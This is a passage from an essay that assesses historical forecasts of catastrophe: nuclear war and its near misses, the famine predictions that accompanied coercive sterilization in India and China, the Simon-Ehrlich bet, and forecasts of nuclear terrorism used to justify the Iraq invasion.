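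Survival does not rule out a 1% annual risk of nuclear war. At that rate, the chance of reaching 2026 without one was nearly even. Survival also does little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, because it is only about twice as likely at the lower figure. Mueller explains the long peace by saying that either people today are "the luckiest people in history" or the alarmists exaggerated the danger. The forecasts of certain war were exaggerated, but he leaves out the possibility that the danger was serious and people had about an even chance of avoiding war.

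The forecasters who gave a rate look the most mistaken. In 1974 a scientist told the writer John McPhee to expect a deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years. At that rate, about 20% a year, the chance of no such explosion since then would be around one in 100,000.

All of these figures assume that the hazard stayed the same from year to year, which it surely didn't. President John F. Kennedy, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If the odds were one in three, and the hazard in every other year was 0.5%, the chance of reaching 2026 without a war is 46%, the same as with a steady 1%. Seventy-seven peaceful years fit both histories equally well, but the two imply different policies. If most of the danger comes in crises, preventing or calming the next one matters far more than shortening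 the nuclear age by a year or two.

A long safe period is also weak evidence about a hazard that is about to change. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1982) gave the example of a tortoise that has settled in a pile of wood meant for a bonfire. The tortoise feels safer each day, but it is wrong, because its safety depends on when somebody lights the fire.

### Did the warnings prevent the war?

The forecasters' defenders can say the warnings worked. If Snow frightened governments into a test ban that made war less likely, the absence of an explosion by 1970 would be a success for him. Forecasters of disaster often hope to be proved wrong this way.

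The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a test ban in August 1963, less than three years after Snow spoke. *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) links the treaty to the chemist Linus Pauling's campaign against testing, for which he had collected thousands of scientists' signatures. But Pauling's petition focused more on radioactive fallout, which was already harming people, than on a future war. The treaty also allowed underground tests. Mueller says the arms control agreements of those years did not reduce either side's nuclear capacity "in the slightest", although they improved the mood.

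Snow got the token he had asked for, but much of what he feared still happened. Stockpiles kept growing, and China tested a bomb in 1964. If he was right that the risk on that path was about 26% a year, the treaty would have had to remove nearly all of it within three years, although it removed no weapons. It seems more plausible that the risk was never that high.

Warnings about particular faults are more likely than general predictions of war to have prevented a disaster. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, after exchanging messages far too slowly during the Cuban crisis. During the 1960s the Americans fitted many of their weapons with coded locks. In 1968 the Pentagon required designers to keep the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident below one in a million. Mueller, who otherwise scorns nuclear fear, concedes that a "healthy appreciation of the dangers"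 led to better practice in strategy and safety. But engineers needed to know which switch might fail, and they could not learn that from Snow's prophecy.

The protests of the early 1980s are a harder case. Huge crowds marched in Europe against NATO's 1979 plan to install new American missiles, but Mueller points out that NATO installed them anyway. He attributes the end of the Cold War to Soviet economic and ideological failure. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the movement much more credit for restraining governments and bringing them to negotiate, and in 1987 the two superpowers did agree to scrap those missiles. Even by Wittner's account, the warnings that helped were conditional. Morgenthau had said that nothing could prevent the war, so he can't consistently claim that his warning prevented it.

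### How close the near misses came

Another defense is that the forecasters were right about the danger and the world was lucky. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that the superpowers could have stumbled toward Armageddon "through muddle and miscalculation". Documents and interviews published since the Cold War provide some support for this view.

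Four weeks after Snow's address, on January 24, 1961, an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps that lead to detonation, and a detonation would have made Snow's prediction correct. Parker Jones, a safety expert at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster.

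On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. One crew member said that the captain, who had no contact with Moscow and thought war might have begun, ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, helped talk him out of it. Other veterans have disputed parts of this account.

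On September 26, 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

It is hard to estimate how much luck this took. Turning near misses into a hazard rate requires estimates of how often they happened and how likely each was to end in an explosion or a war. The documents help with the frequency, but the likelihood is mostly guesswork. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack even if he had believed it. Jones's switch was a safety device, and it worked. Such a case can be interpreted as showing either that only one thin barrier was left or that the system had several barriers and one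 of them held.

Careful people disagreed widely about how likely war was during the Cuban crisis. Kennedy put the odds at one in three or worse. Mueller cites David Welch and James Blight, two analysts of the White House transcripts, who wrote in the 1980s that the odds of the Americans going to war were "next to zero", even if the Soviets had held out for an embarrassing deal. They had good evidence of Kennedy's intentions, but they wrote before historians learned about the submarine's torpedo or the short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet troops already had in Cuba. A war could have begun without Kennedy choosing it.

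The long peace sets a limit on how dangerous the near misses can have been on average. If there were twelve serious ones, each with a 5% chance of leading to war, the world had a 54% chance of escaping all twelve. At 25% each, the chance of escape was about 3%, and at 50% it was about one in 4,000. One or two may have had even odds of leading to war, but it is very unlikely that all of them did. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, replying to Mueller in *Foreign Affairs*, compared continued reliance on nuclear weapons to Russian roulette. With a one-in-six chance of death in each round, a player would have about an 89% chance of dying within twelve rounds.

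### Who would be left to notice?

The last defense is that only survivors can look back at the record, so the past may look safer than it was. This is called an observation selection effect. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, then anyone who studies the question will find that no nuclear war has happened, whether the hazard was 0.1% a year or 10%.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow" in a paper of 2010. The effect depends on how likely people are to survive the disaster. Let *N* be the chance of no war over the whole period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives a war if there is one. Then, among all the possible histories that leave somebody alive:

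share with no war in their past = *N* / (*N* + (1 − *N*) × *Q*)

If the chance of nuclear war were 10% a year, the chance of avoiding war throughout the period would be 0.03%. If a war would certainly kill everyone, all histories with survivors would be free of war, so survivors should not be surprised by a peaceful past. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a war, about 0.03% of the histories with survivors would be free of war, so the selection effect would make almost no difference. Even if a war had a 99% chance of killing everyone, that share would be only 3%.

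So the effect matters for extinction and hardly at all for disasters that leave many people alive. It doesn't help Snow's forecast, because a single bomb going off in North Carolina would have left plenty of witnesses. It helps most forecasts of full-scale war only a little. Russell cites a Pentagon estimate from 1958 that a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Russians and everyone in Western Europe and Britain. That would have been the worst event in history, but more than two billion people, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America, would have survived. Later research on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, made a much higher toll plausible but did not make extinction likely.

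When the catastrophe in question is extinction, people disagree about whether the anthropic shadow exists. Those who believe in it take the existence of observers as given. They argue that any observers would see a clean record whether the hazard was high or low, so the record isn't evidence for either. Their opponents think that being alive is itself evidence. They can appeal to the philosopher John Leslie's example of a prisoner who survives because fifty marksmen fire at him and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. In the same way, people who are still here after seventy-seven years have some reason to think that the hazard was low.

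Leslie's example is persuasive for a hazard that began within living memory. People alive in 1949 could have asked whether they would still be alive in 2026, and many were. Which side is right matters little for nuclear war unless such a war would almost certainly have killed everyone.

### The cost of alarm

Mueller argues that the mistaken forecasts did harm. He cites an estimate that the United States spent between $5.5 trillion and $10 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, chiefly to deter a Soviet attack that he thinks Moscow never wanted to make. He also thinks fear of nuclear weapons has caused more deaths than the weapons themselves. His main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which President George W. Bush justified partly by the need to keep Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. Mueller says the war and its aftermath killed hundreds of thousands of people,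 and he doubts Saddam could have done anything worse with a small nuclear arsenal.

The historian Francis Gavin reached a related conclusion about the spread of nuclear weapons in "Same As It Ever Was" (2009–10). In the early 1960s American officials feared a Chinese bomb, and the director of the CIA predicted that it would make nuclear war "almost inevitable". The Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied attacks on China's nuclear plants and decided against them. According to Mueller's (2010) summary of Gavin in *Article Review 1*, China became "less aggressive and more mature" once it had the bomb, and built far fewer weapons than it could have. The predicted nuclear war didn't happen, and attacking China in 1964 to prevent it would have started a war.

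Mueller thinks there was nothing to fear, but Gavin thinks the Cold War confrontations were dangerous, more so than the present threat from Iran or North Korea. Mueller criticizes him for this and calls the confrontations closer to farce. Gavin's position fits the survival record better, since a danger can be real even when the usual predictions about it are alarmist.

Mueller's critics have a good answer to his complaint about cost. If a nuclear war would kill 200 million people, a hazard of 1% a year means 2 million expected deaths a year. A precaution that removes a tenth of that hazard saves an average of 200,000 lives a year, which is close to the highest estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The long peace can't show that the hazard was lower than 1%. So even a lot of wasted alarm might have been worth accepting if it produced the direct link to Moscow and the locks on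 the bombs.

But the same multiplication made preventive war look attractive in 1948, and would have made bombing China look attractive in 1964. The multiplication works for coded locks because they cost little, kill nobody and are useful whether the hazard is 1% or 0.1%. An invasion kills people at once, whatever the hazard is, and may increase it. Mueller has good grounds for objecting to the invasions, but much weaker grounds for telling his readers to sleep well.

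## 1967–1990: Famine forecasts and coercive population control

Governments carried out remedies that accompanied the famine forecasts of these years, but none started a war to forestall the nuclear catastrophe that many people predicted at the same time. India sterilized more than eight million people in under a year, and China limited most urban couples to one child for over three decades. The famine forecasts were badly wrong. They contributed less to these programs than people often assume, because both had older origins and other motives.

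### Sorting the hungry

In 1967 William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* They predicted that by about 1975 hungry countries would need far more grain than the United States could spare. They proposed choosing among these countries by triage, as army doctors do when they have too many wounded and treat only those whom treatment can save. They judged India, Egypt and Haiti to be beyond saving and said they should get nothing. Feeding a hopeless nation, they wrote, was "to throw sand in the ocean". They thought Libya and the Gambia could manage alone, so the grain should go to countries like Pakistan and Tunisia.

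Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) reached many more readers. Ehrlich was a butterfly specialist at Stanford who was also very good on television. He wrote on the first page that the battle to feed humanity was over, that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He saw "no rational choice" except some form of the Paddocks' plan.

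Ehrlich wanted incentives for Americans to have fewer children, and compulsion if those failed. An Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, had suggested sterilizing every man with three or more children. Ehrlich thought Washington should have pressed India to go ahead, and should have sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. He called this "coercion in a good cause". By 1971, according to EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published*, he was urging governments to make it a crime to have more than two children.

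Ehrlich compared population growth to a cancer that only radical surgery could cure, much as Bostrom would later compare launching superintelligence to a heart operation. He also offered a version of Pascal's wager, writing that if he had the facts wrong, people would "still be better fed, better housed, and happier". That claim is hard to reconcile with a plan to end food aid to India. It also ignores the men who would be sterilized, whom the policy would harm whether or not the famine arrived.

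In *On the Survival of People and Nations*, the philosopher Ernest Partridge (1980) identified a problem with treating countries like patients in triage. A doctor can judge conclusively that a man will die of his wounds, but the Paddocks' judgments rested partly on the quality of a country's leaders, and leaders change. They praised Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who imposed martial law five years later. They complained of Egypt's hostility to the United States under Gamal Abdel Nasser, who died in 1970 and whose successor became an American ally. They also didn't explain why starving Indians would remain peaceful while American ships unloaded grain at Karachi, in neighboring Pakistan.

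### Grain on a short tether

The US government was using food as leverage before either book came out. According to The Quint, a drought in 1965 cut India's grain harvest from 89 million tons to 72 million, and President Lyndon Johnson put the country on a "short tether", approving shipments for only a month or two at a time.

One of Johnson's reasons was that he wanted India to invest in its own farms. According to The Globalist's *US India Dealing with Monsoon Failure*, an Indian official asked about the country's grain reserves had replied that they were in Kansas. Johnson was also angry that India criticized his war in Vietnam, and the Miller Center's *No "One-Way Deal"* (1966) records him telling his agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, that he wanted something in return. By that November, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, he was worrying about "give-aways"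 when the American grain surplus had run down. Population was also a factor. In a message on food aid, Johnson said that countries short of food must put more of their own money into voluntary family planning. The same message called food aid "an inescapable duty of the world community", a position very different from the Paddocks'.

The United States kept sending grain to India, though nervously. In March 1966 the White House announced $1 billion of food aid over eighteen months, according to The American Presidency Project (1966). That December, India Before 91 (1966) reports, Johnson waited for two teams from Congress to report before he released another 900,000 tons. Ehrlich put the American shipments for 1966 at nine million tons, a quarter of the US wheat crop. That was enough grain for about 60 million people for a year at the rate Indians were then eating it. If Johnson had believed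 the forecast of famine and stopped sending grain, his decision might have made the forecast come true.

A very different kind of forecast from Ehrlich's did help to get the ships moving. The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine* tells how Lester Brown, a young analyst in Freeman's department, went to India in 1965 to review a farm plan and began piecing together signs that the harvest was failing. His estimate concerned a single crop a few months ahead, so anyone could check it soon, and the remedy was to send food.

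Triage became a popular idea again during the food shortages of 1973–75. Laurence Simon noted in *The Ethics of Triage* (1975) that a congressional subcommittee had raised the idea, and Alan Berg of the World Bank drafted a rebuttal, *Fear of Trying* (1975). The United States never adopted triage as policy. It did delay food for Bangladesh in 1974, as a famine was beginning there, partly because Bangladesh had sold jute sacks to Cuba, a reason unrelated to carrying capacity.

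### Sterilization under India's Emergency

India had made family planning a government program in the early 1950s, and sterilization was part of it from 1951, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *India the Emergency and the Politics of Mass Sterilization*. Some of the ideas behind the program came from eugenics, an older movement to improve populations by controlling who has children. The Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* quotes the historian Gyan Prakash on the fear that "the poorest and the least capable" would outnumber the fittest. During the Cold War, Western governments also worried that crowded, poor countries would turn communist.

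Coercion also began before India's Emergency. In a 2006 article, the historian Matthew Connelly describes officials in the 1960s working to numerical targets and paying people to be sterilized. They found recruits most easily where food was short.

The Emergency began as a political crisis. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi faced growing calls to resign after a court convicted her of campaign fraud. According to EBSCO, she suspended civil liberties, canceled elections and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, then made mass sterilization the center of his own five-point program. At a United Nations conference in 1974, the delegation of the health minister, Karan Singh, had argued that development was the best contraceptive. In April 1976 Singh justified mass sterilization by saying that time was too short to wait for education and economic development to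 bring births down.

*Male sterilization and violence* reports that India's campaign sterilized 8.3 million people between April 1976 and February 1977. About 6.2 million were men, up from roughly 1.5 million the year before. The government gave sterilization quotas to its employees, down to policemen and train conductors. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008) from *Fatal Misconception*, his history of the population control movement, Connelly writes that Indians who refused could lose irrigation water, electricity, ration cards, medical care, rickshaw licenses and promotions, among other things. Teachers could expel pupils whose parents had not been sterilized.

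The Shah Commission, which the next government set up to investigate the Emergency, counted 1,774 deaths connected with the sterilizations and hundreds of complaints that doctors had sterilized unmarried people. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, had said that "at long last" India was moving to "effectively address its population problem", according to Air & Space Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*.

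In January 1977 Gandhi called an election, and in March her party lost power for the first time since independence. It won no seats in Uttar Pradesh or Bihar. Voters had many other reasons to be angry, but the party did much better in the south, where the sterilization drive had been milder. Sterilizations fell below a million the following year. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* points out that the program concentrated on women when it recovered.

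Nobody was expecting a famine by the time of the Emergency, and India had just brought in a record harvest of about 121 million tons. In *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, Rebecca Jane Williams uses the Shah Commission's archive to conclude that family planning became so important during the Emergency because the government meant it as a technical fix for poverty. Famine forecasts therefore can't have been the immediate cause. India also didn't need Ehrlich, an American biologist, to suggest compulsion, since he had taken the idea from an Indian minister. But he bears some responsibility, because he told a mass audience that such a plan deserved foreign help and helped create the mood in which men like McNamara applauded it when it came. Ehrlich did not accept any blame for the abuses, and Air & Space Magazine agrees that he never advocated the brutality.

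### China's four billion

The link between a projection and a policy is easier to trace in China, as the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh does in *Just One Child* (2008). At a 1978 conference in Helsinki, Song Jian, a specialist in missile guidance, met European engineers who modeled population with the mathematics of control systems. Their work was related to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome that used a computer model to predict a collapse in the following century. Back home, Song and his colleagues projected China's population a hundred years ahead. They calculated that if women went on having three children each, the country would have more than four billion people by 2080. They thought it could comfortably support about 700 million.

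Greenhalgh argues that these charts, backed by the prestige of rocket science, made one child per couple look like the only solution. China's leaders adopted the rule in 1980, but they already wanted slower population growth, mainly to raise income per head by the end of the century. An often heavy-handed campaign for later marriages and fewer births had been running for most of the 1970s, and Chinese fertility fell during those years from nearly six children per woman to under three. Song's frightening projection therefore assumed that fertility would stay constant when it had just halved.

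In 1983 alone, Chinese doctors carried out about 20 million sterilizations, mostly on women. Air & Space Magazine puts the number of coerced abortions over the life of the one-child policy at possibly 100 million, a figure that is very hard to check. One critic, Liang Zhongtang, had proposed allowing everyone two children if they married late and spaced the births widely. From 1985 the government let him try this in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi province. Yicheng's population grew by about 21% between the censuses of 1982 and 2000, while China's grew by about 25%. This is only one county, but it suggests that a much gentler rule would have limited population growth about as well. Today China's population is shrinking and the government pays parents to have children.

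### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s (Ehrlich) | 1968 | 4 to 5 million famine deaths |
| Substantial rise in the world death rate (Ehrlich) | 1968 | Fell from 12 or 13 per thousand to about 10 by 1980 |
| India can't feed 200 million more people by 1980 (Raymond Ewell) | about 1967 | It added nearly that many, and ate slightly more grain per head than in 1967 |
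| Two-to-one odds that Indian harvests stay between 88 and 96 million tons for two or three years (Louis Bean) | about 1968 | 94, then 99.5, then 108 million tons |
| World population doubling about every 37 years (Ehrlich) | 1968 | Took about 44 years |

The count of famine deaths comes from the economist Stephen Devereux, who attributes most of them to war. Even if "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million, Ehrlich's forecast was at least forty times too high. A more generous test would include everyone who dies of disease because hunger has weakened them. In 1968 Ehrlich quoted an estimate of 3.5 million such deaths a year, or 35 million over a decade at a constant rate. But he called that a "mere handful" compared with what was coming, and the average person's food supply then rose. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, it went from about 2,360 calories a day in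 the mid-1960s to 2,440 in the mid-1970s and 2,650 in the mid-1980s.

Bean, whom Ehrlich quotes, deserves credit for stating odds. He gave a probability of two-thirds and was right in one year of three, for a Brier score of 0.33 (lower is better). Someone who said "fifty-fifty" each time would have scored 0.25. Bean relied on eighteen years of Indian harvests, and his method failed because farmers were changing their seed at the time.

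Ehrlich's main mistake was also to discount new technology because nobody could yet measure its potential. He was roughly right about population growth, but his famine forecast failed because he was wrong about food supply. He had heard of the new wheat and rice varieties and called them hopeful, yet he gave them almost no weight. He should have widened his range of outcomes to reflect the uncertainty, but he kept it narrow and stayed certain of his forecast.

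His mistake about fertility mattered more in the long run. He mocked "professional optimists" who took falling birth rates as a good sign, comparing them to someone who sees spring coming because December 22 is two degrees warmer than December 21. The world's population growth rate was then at or just past its peak of a little over 2% a year, and it has been falling since. Women had about five children on average in the late 1960s and have a little over two now. Ehrlich later attributed the drop in fertility to women's education and jobs, better access to contraception and the rising cost of children, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation*.

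Sources still disagree somewhat about why India's fertility fell. The Association for Asian Studies credits sterilization with lowering it from 3.4 children per woman in the 1990s to 2.2 in 2016, while Gulf News' *A population control policy stuck in the past* credits social and economic progress. Sterilization is the contraceptive method Indian couples use most, so the Association is right about how they limited births, but they wanted smaller families mostly because of social and economic progress.

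Sterilization couldn't have stopped the famine even if the forecast had been right. If India had halved its birth rate overnight in 1968, its population ten years later would have been at most 18% smaller than it otherwise would have been. The difference would have been entirely children under ten, who eat perhaps half as much as adults, so the country's food needs would have been reduced by less than a tenth at the end of the decade and by much less before that. India's harvest grew by about a third over those years. Ehrlich knew about the delay, and wrote that even drastic population control needs "decades to work". He used a disaster he predicted within nine years to justify urgent measures that could only help against one a generation away, and a disaster that distant would have left time to try persuasion first.

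### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought the whole school was wrong, because people who run short of something find more of it or invent a substitute. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides drew up a contract on $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

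The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, and all five metals got cheaper. Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07 because the basket had lost about 58% of its value.

People have made too much of the bet, since the prices of metals such as tungsten are poor evidence about famine and a single decade is a small sample. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran it for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won about 61% of the time. Simon had some luck in starting after the price booms of the 1970s. Still, Ehrlich's side had picked the metals and the dates, and had evidently expected to win. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the amount of rice and wheat grown per person. Simon turned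 it down, saying he wanted to bet on human welfare itself.

### Ehrlich's replies

Ehrlich later said that critics had mistaken his scenarios for predictions. That is a fair complaint about one chapter of *The Population Bomb*, where he describes several futures and warns readers that they are only possibilities. The complaint doesn't apply to the famine forecast, which appears on the opening page without that warning. In 1970 he told CBS News that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come".

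His second reply, which was true, was that there were famines in the 1970s. Hunger killed people on a large scale in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Time warned in those years that one poor harvest could bring massive hunger to India. A reader in 1974 could reasonably have thought Ehrlich was being proved right. But Ehrlich could not have said that his warning prevented the rest of the famine he had predicted, because he had said in advance that nothing could prevent it.

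Paul Ehrlich also argued that the disaster he had predicted was only delayed. In 2009 he and his wife Anne, the uncredited co-author of *The Population Bomb*, said the book's worst flaw might have been too much optimism, and in 2023 he was still calling humanity unsustainable on television. A historian writing for The Conversation defends part of his argument, because more people do mean more carbon emissions and about 8,500 young children still die of malnutrition every day. An ecological crisis may still come, but one that arrives sixty or a hundred years after his forecast would not vindicate his call for compulsion, which he based on a famine nine years away. In the meantime, fertility fell by more than half, mostly without compulsion.

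The dispute over Ehrlich's forecasts continued after his death in March 2026. That December, in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Jerusalem Demsas (2026) attacked a tribute in a leading scientific journal for giving *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph and putting "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She is right that a scientific tribute should have dealt with the forecasts, but her title goes too far, because his forecast of population growth was close.

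### The seeds that worked

Fear of famine also helped justify a new technology, and this one succeeded. In the 1960s, plant breeders, including the American Norman Borlaug in Mexico, developed short, sturdy wheat and rice that could carry much heavier heads of grain when watered and fertilized. Johnson meant his short tether partly to push India toward this kind of farming, though India's agriculture minister, Chidambaram Subramaniam, wanted it anyway. In 1966 India imported 18,000 tons of Mexican wheat seed. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* says farmers learned to grow three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land.

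Borlaug feared population growth much as Ehrlich did, but he proposed a different response. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said that the new crops had given humanity only a few more decades and that people would have to curb their numbers.

New seed could raise a harvest within months, soon enough to prevent a famine in the 1970s. Breeders could test it on a few plots before a country depended on it for food. A farmer who disliked the results could go back to his old variety the next year, whereas few of the men sterilized in 1976 ever had the operation reversed. Cheap grain is also worth having even if no famine is coming. The seeds were therefore more like the coded locks on nuclear weapons than like a preventive war, and Ehrlich's wager is a fairly good argument for them, though it fails as an argument for sterilization.

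The Green Revolution had drawbacks. Farmers in Punjab have pumped out groundwater faster than rain replaces it, pesticides have poisoned people and rivers, and in the early years farmers with irrigated land gained most. Ehrlich warned about the pesticides at the time, with some reason. Johnson's role was also partly coercive, because he was bargaining with a government while its people were hungry.

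Birth control can pass the same tests if people are free to refuse it. In 1977, researchers in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, began sending health workers to women's homes in about half the villages to offer a choice of contraceptives. The other villages kept the ordinary government service. By the mid-1990s, women in the visited villages were having about 15% fewer children than women in the others.

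## 2001–2025: Nuclear terrorism, pandemics and a warming climate

By 2000 few Western governments still worried about a world famine. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they began planning for a new disaster, a terrorist attack with a nuclear bomb. Scientists were also warning of pandemics and climate change. No nuclear terrorist attack happened in this period, but a pandemic did, and the planet warmed about as fast as climate models had projected. People used these warnings to argue for invading Iraq, for experiments that make viruses more contagious, and for blocking some sunlight to cool the planet.

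### "More likely than not"

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, made the best-known forecast. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror*, Allison (2004) wrote that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States would be "more likely than not in the decade ahead" unless Washington changed course quickly. He bet skeptical colleagues $51 against their $49 that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb by the end of 2014, and he lost.

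In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2018), a later review of his forecast, Allison described it as a prediction of an attack "somewhere in the world", which is easier to fulfil than a prediction of one on the United States. He still stood by it. He argued, correctly, that if a coin is weighted to land heads 51% of the time, a single tails is very weak evidence about the weighting.

Allison had also attached a condition. According to the Belfer Center's *nuclear attack worst case reality*, his forecast applied if governments stayed "on autopilot", doing no more than they were already doing. They did much more, so he could say that they had changed the odds. But in 2018, after reviewing what had raised and lowered the danger, he put the chance of an attack between 2015 and the end of 2024 at 51% or higher. If the new precautions had greatly reduced the risk, this second estimate should have been lower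 than the first. No attack came in that decade either. Two decades without an attack had a 24% chance if Allison was right both times, and a 90% chance if the true risk was 5% a decade. The record favors the lower figure by nearly four to one, but that is well short of proof.

In 2007 Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, told a congressional hearing that there was a 20% chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year, though it might be 10%. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that a 20% annual chance compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and estimated that the true figure was about a tenth of Garwin's.

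Senator Richard Lugar collected a wider range of views for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). He sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and the spread of weapons, and 85 replied. They included Allison and Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left the Manhattan Project. The median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20%. The average was higher, at 29%, because some gave very high figures, including four who thought an attack was certain.

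| Forecast | Chance over ten years | Chance of a quiet decade if right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear terrorism (Allison, 2004) | 51% | 49% | 0.26 |
| Nuclear terrorism (Allison, 2018, for 2015–24) | 51% | 49% | 0.26 |
| Nuclear explosion in a Western city (Garwin, 2007) | 89% | 11% | 0.80 |
| Nuclear attack anywhere (Lugar median) | 20% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Major biological terrorism (Lugar median) | 20% | 80% | 0.04 |
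| Major chemical terrorism (Lugar median) | 15% | 85% | 0.02 |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city (Lugar median) | 40% | 60% | 0.16 |

None of the attacks in Lugar's survey had happened when Booker, Baxter and Scouras examined the results in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), which calls the experts' predictions poor. That seems a little harsh on the median estimates, since someone who gives a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within a decade still thinks one is unlikely. But Lugar thought the answers implied a risk of up to 70% that at least one of the four kinds of attack would occur within ten years, and none did.

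The answers also suggest that some experts paid little attention to the time period in the question. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years. At a constant yearly risk, a 15% chance over five years would rise to about 28% over ten.

The experts did worst on a question with a clearer answer. Lugar asked how many more countries would get nuclear weapons within twenty years, and the median reply was six. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and no other country has joined the nuclear powers since. Only three of the 63 people who answered had predicted fewer than two.

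Lugar warned readers that his survey was not a scientific poll, but few seem to have taken much notice. Booker and her colleagues found 119 documents that cited it and judged that 105 had used it uncritically.

### Locking up uranium and invading Iraq

Allison's remedy was much better than his forecast. He wanted governments to secure or destroy the enriched uranium and plutonium that any nuclear bomb needs. He reported that by 2018 more than a dozen countries had given up all their weapons-usable material, and over fifty civilian research reactors had closed or switched to a less dangerous fuel. He conceded that it hardly mattered whether the odds of an attack were 51% or 15%, because these precautions were cheap and the attack would be devastating.

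In *The Dangers of Alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2015) doubts that precautions explain why the feared attacks didn't happen. He points out that the world is full of unprotected targets, so capable and determined terrorists could have struck many of them whatever the police did. This is a good reason to think terrorists are less capable than officials feared. It is weaker as an objection to guarding uranium, because a terrorist who finds an airport well protected can attack a shopping mall instead, but has no substitute for bomb material.

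President George W. Bush had already used the fear of nuclear terrorism to argue for a war. His administration's *National Security Strategy* of 2002 held that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", and that the United States might have to act first even if it didn't know when or where an enemy would attack. Advocates of preventive war had reasoned much the same way in the 1940s. In his *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio*, in October 2002, Bush admitted that no course was free of risk but called waiting "the riskiest of all options". He said Saddam Hussein might build a nuclear weapon, or give a chemical or biological one to terrorists. To people who worried that an invasion would make things worse, he replied that the situation "could hardly get worse".

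The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the inspectors they sent in afterward, reported in *Nuclear* that Saddam had ended his nuclear program in 1991 and that they had found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. Senior Iraqis did assume that he would restart it once the United Nations lifted its sanctions, so there was some long-term danger if the sanctions ended. Chilcot (2016) presented the findings of Britain's official inquiry in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*. He said that British intelligence had told its government before the war that Iraq could not develop a nuclear weapon while the sanctions remained effective. He concluded that there was no imminent threat and that containment could have continued for some time.

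The argument for invading would have been weak even if Iraq had possessed the weapons, because a more dangerous arsenal would also have made it more dangerous to corner Saddam. Prime Minister Tony Blair had received warnings that military action would increase the threat from al-Qaeda and might put Iraq's weapons into the hands of terrorists. Bush himself said that a regime facing its end might "attempt cruel and desperate measures".

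Chilcot reported that the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis by July 2009. If a terrorist nuclear bomb would kill 500,000 people, the war would have had to reduce the chance of such an attack by 30 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost. Even if the worldwide chance was 51%, as Allison estimated, the war would have had to eliminate more than half of it, and Iraq had no nuclear program. Allison later wrote that the United States had created new enemies by invading and occupying Iraq and Afghanistan.

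### The pandemic that came

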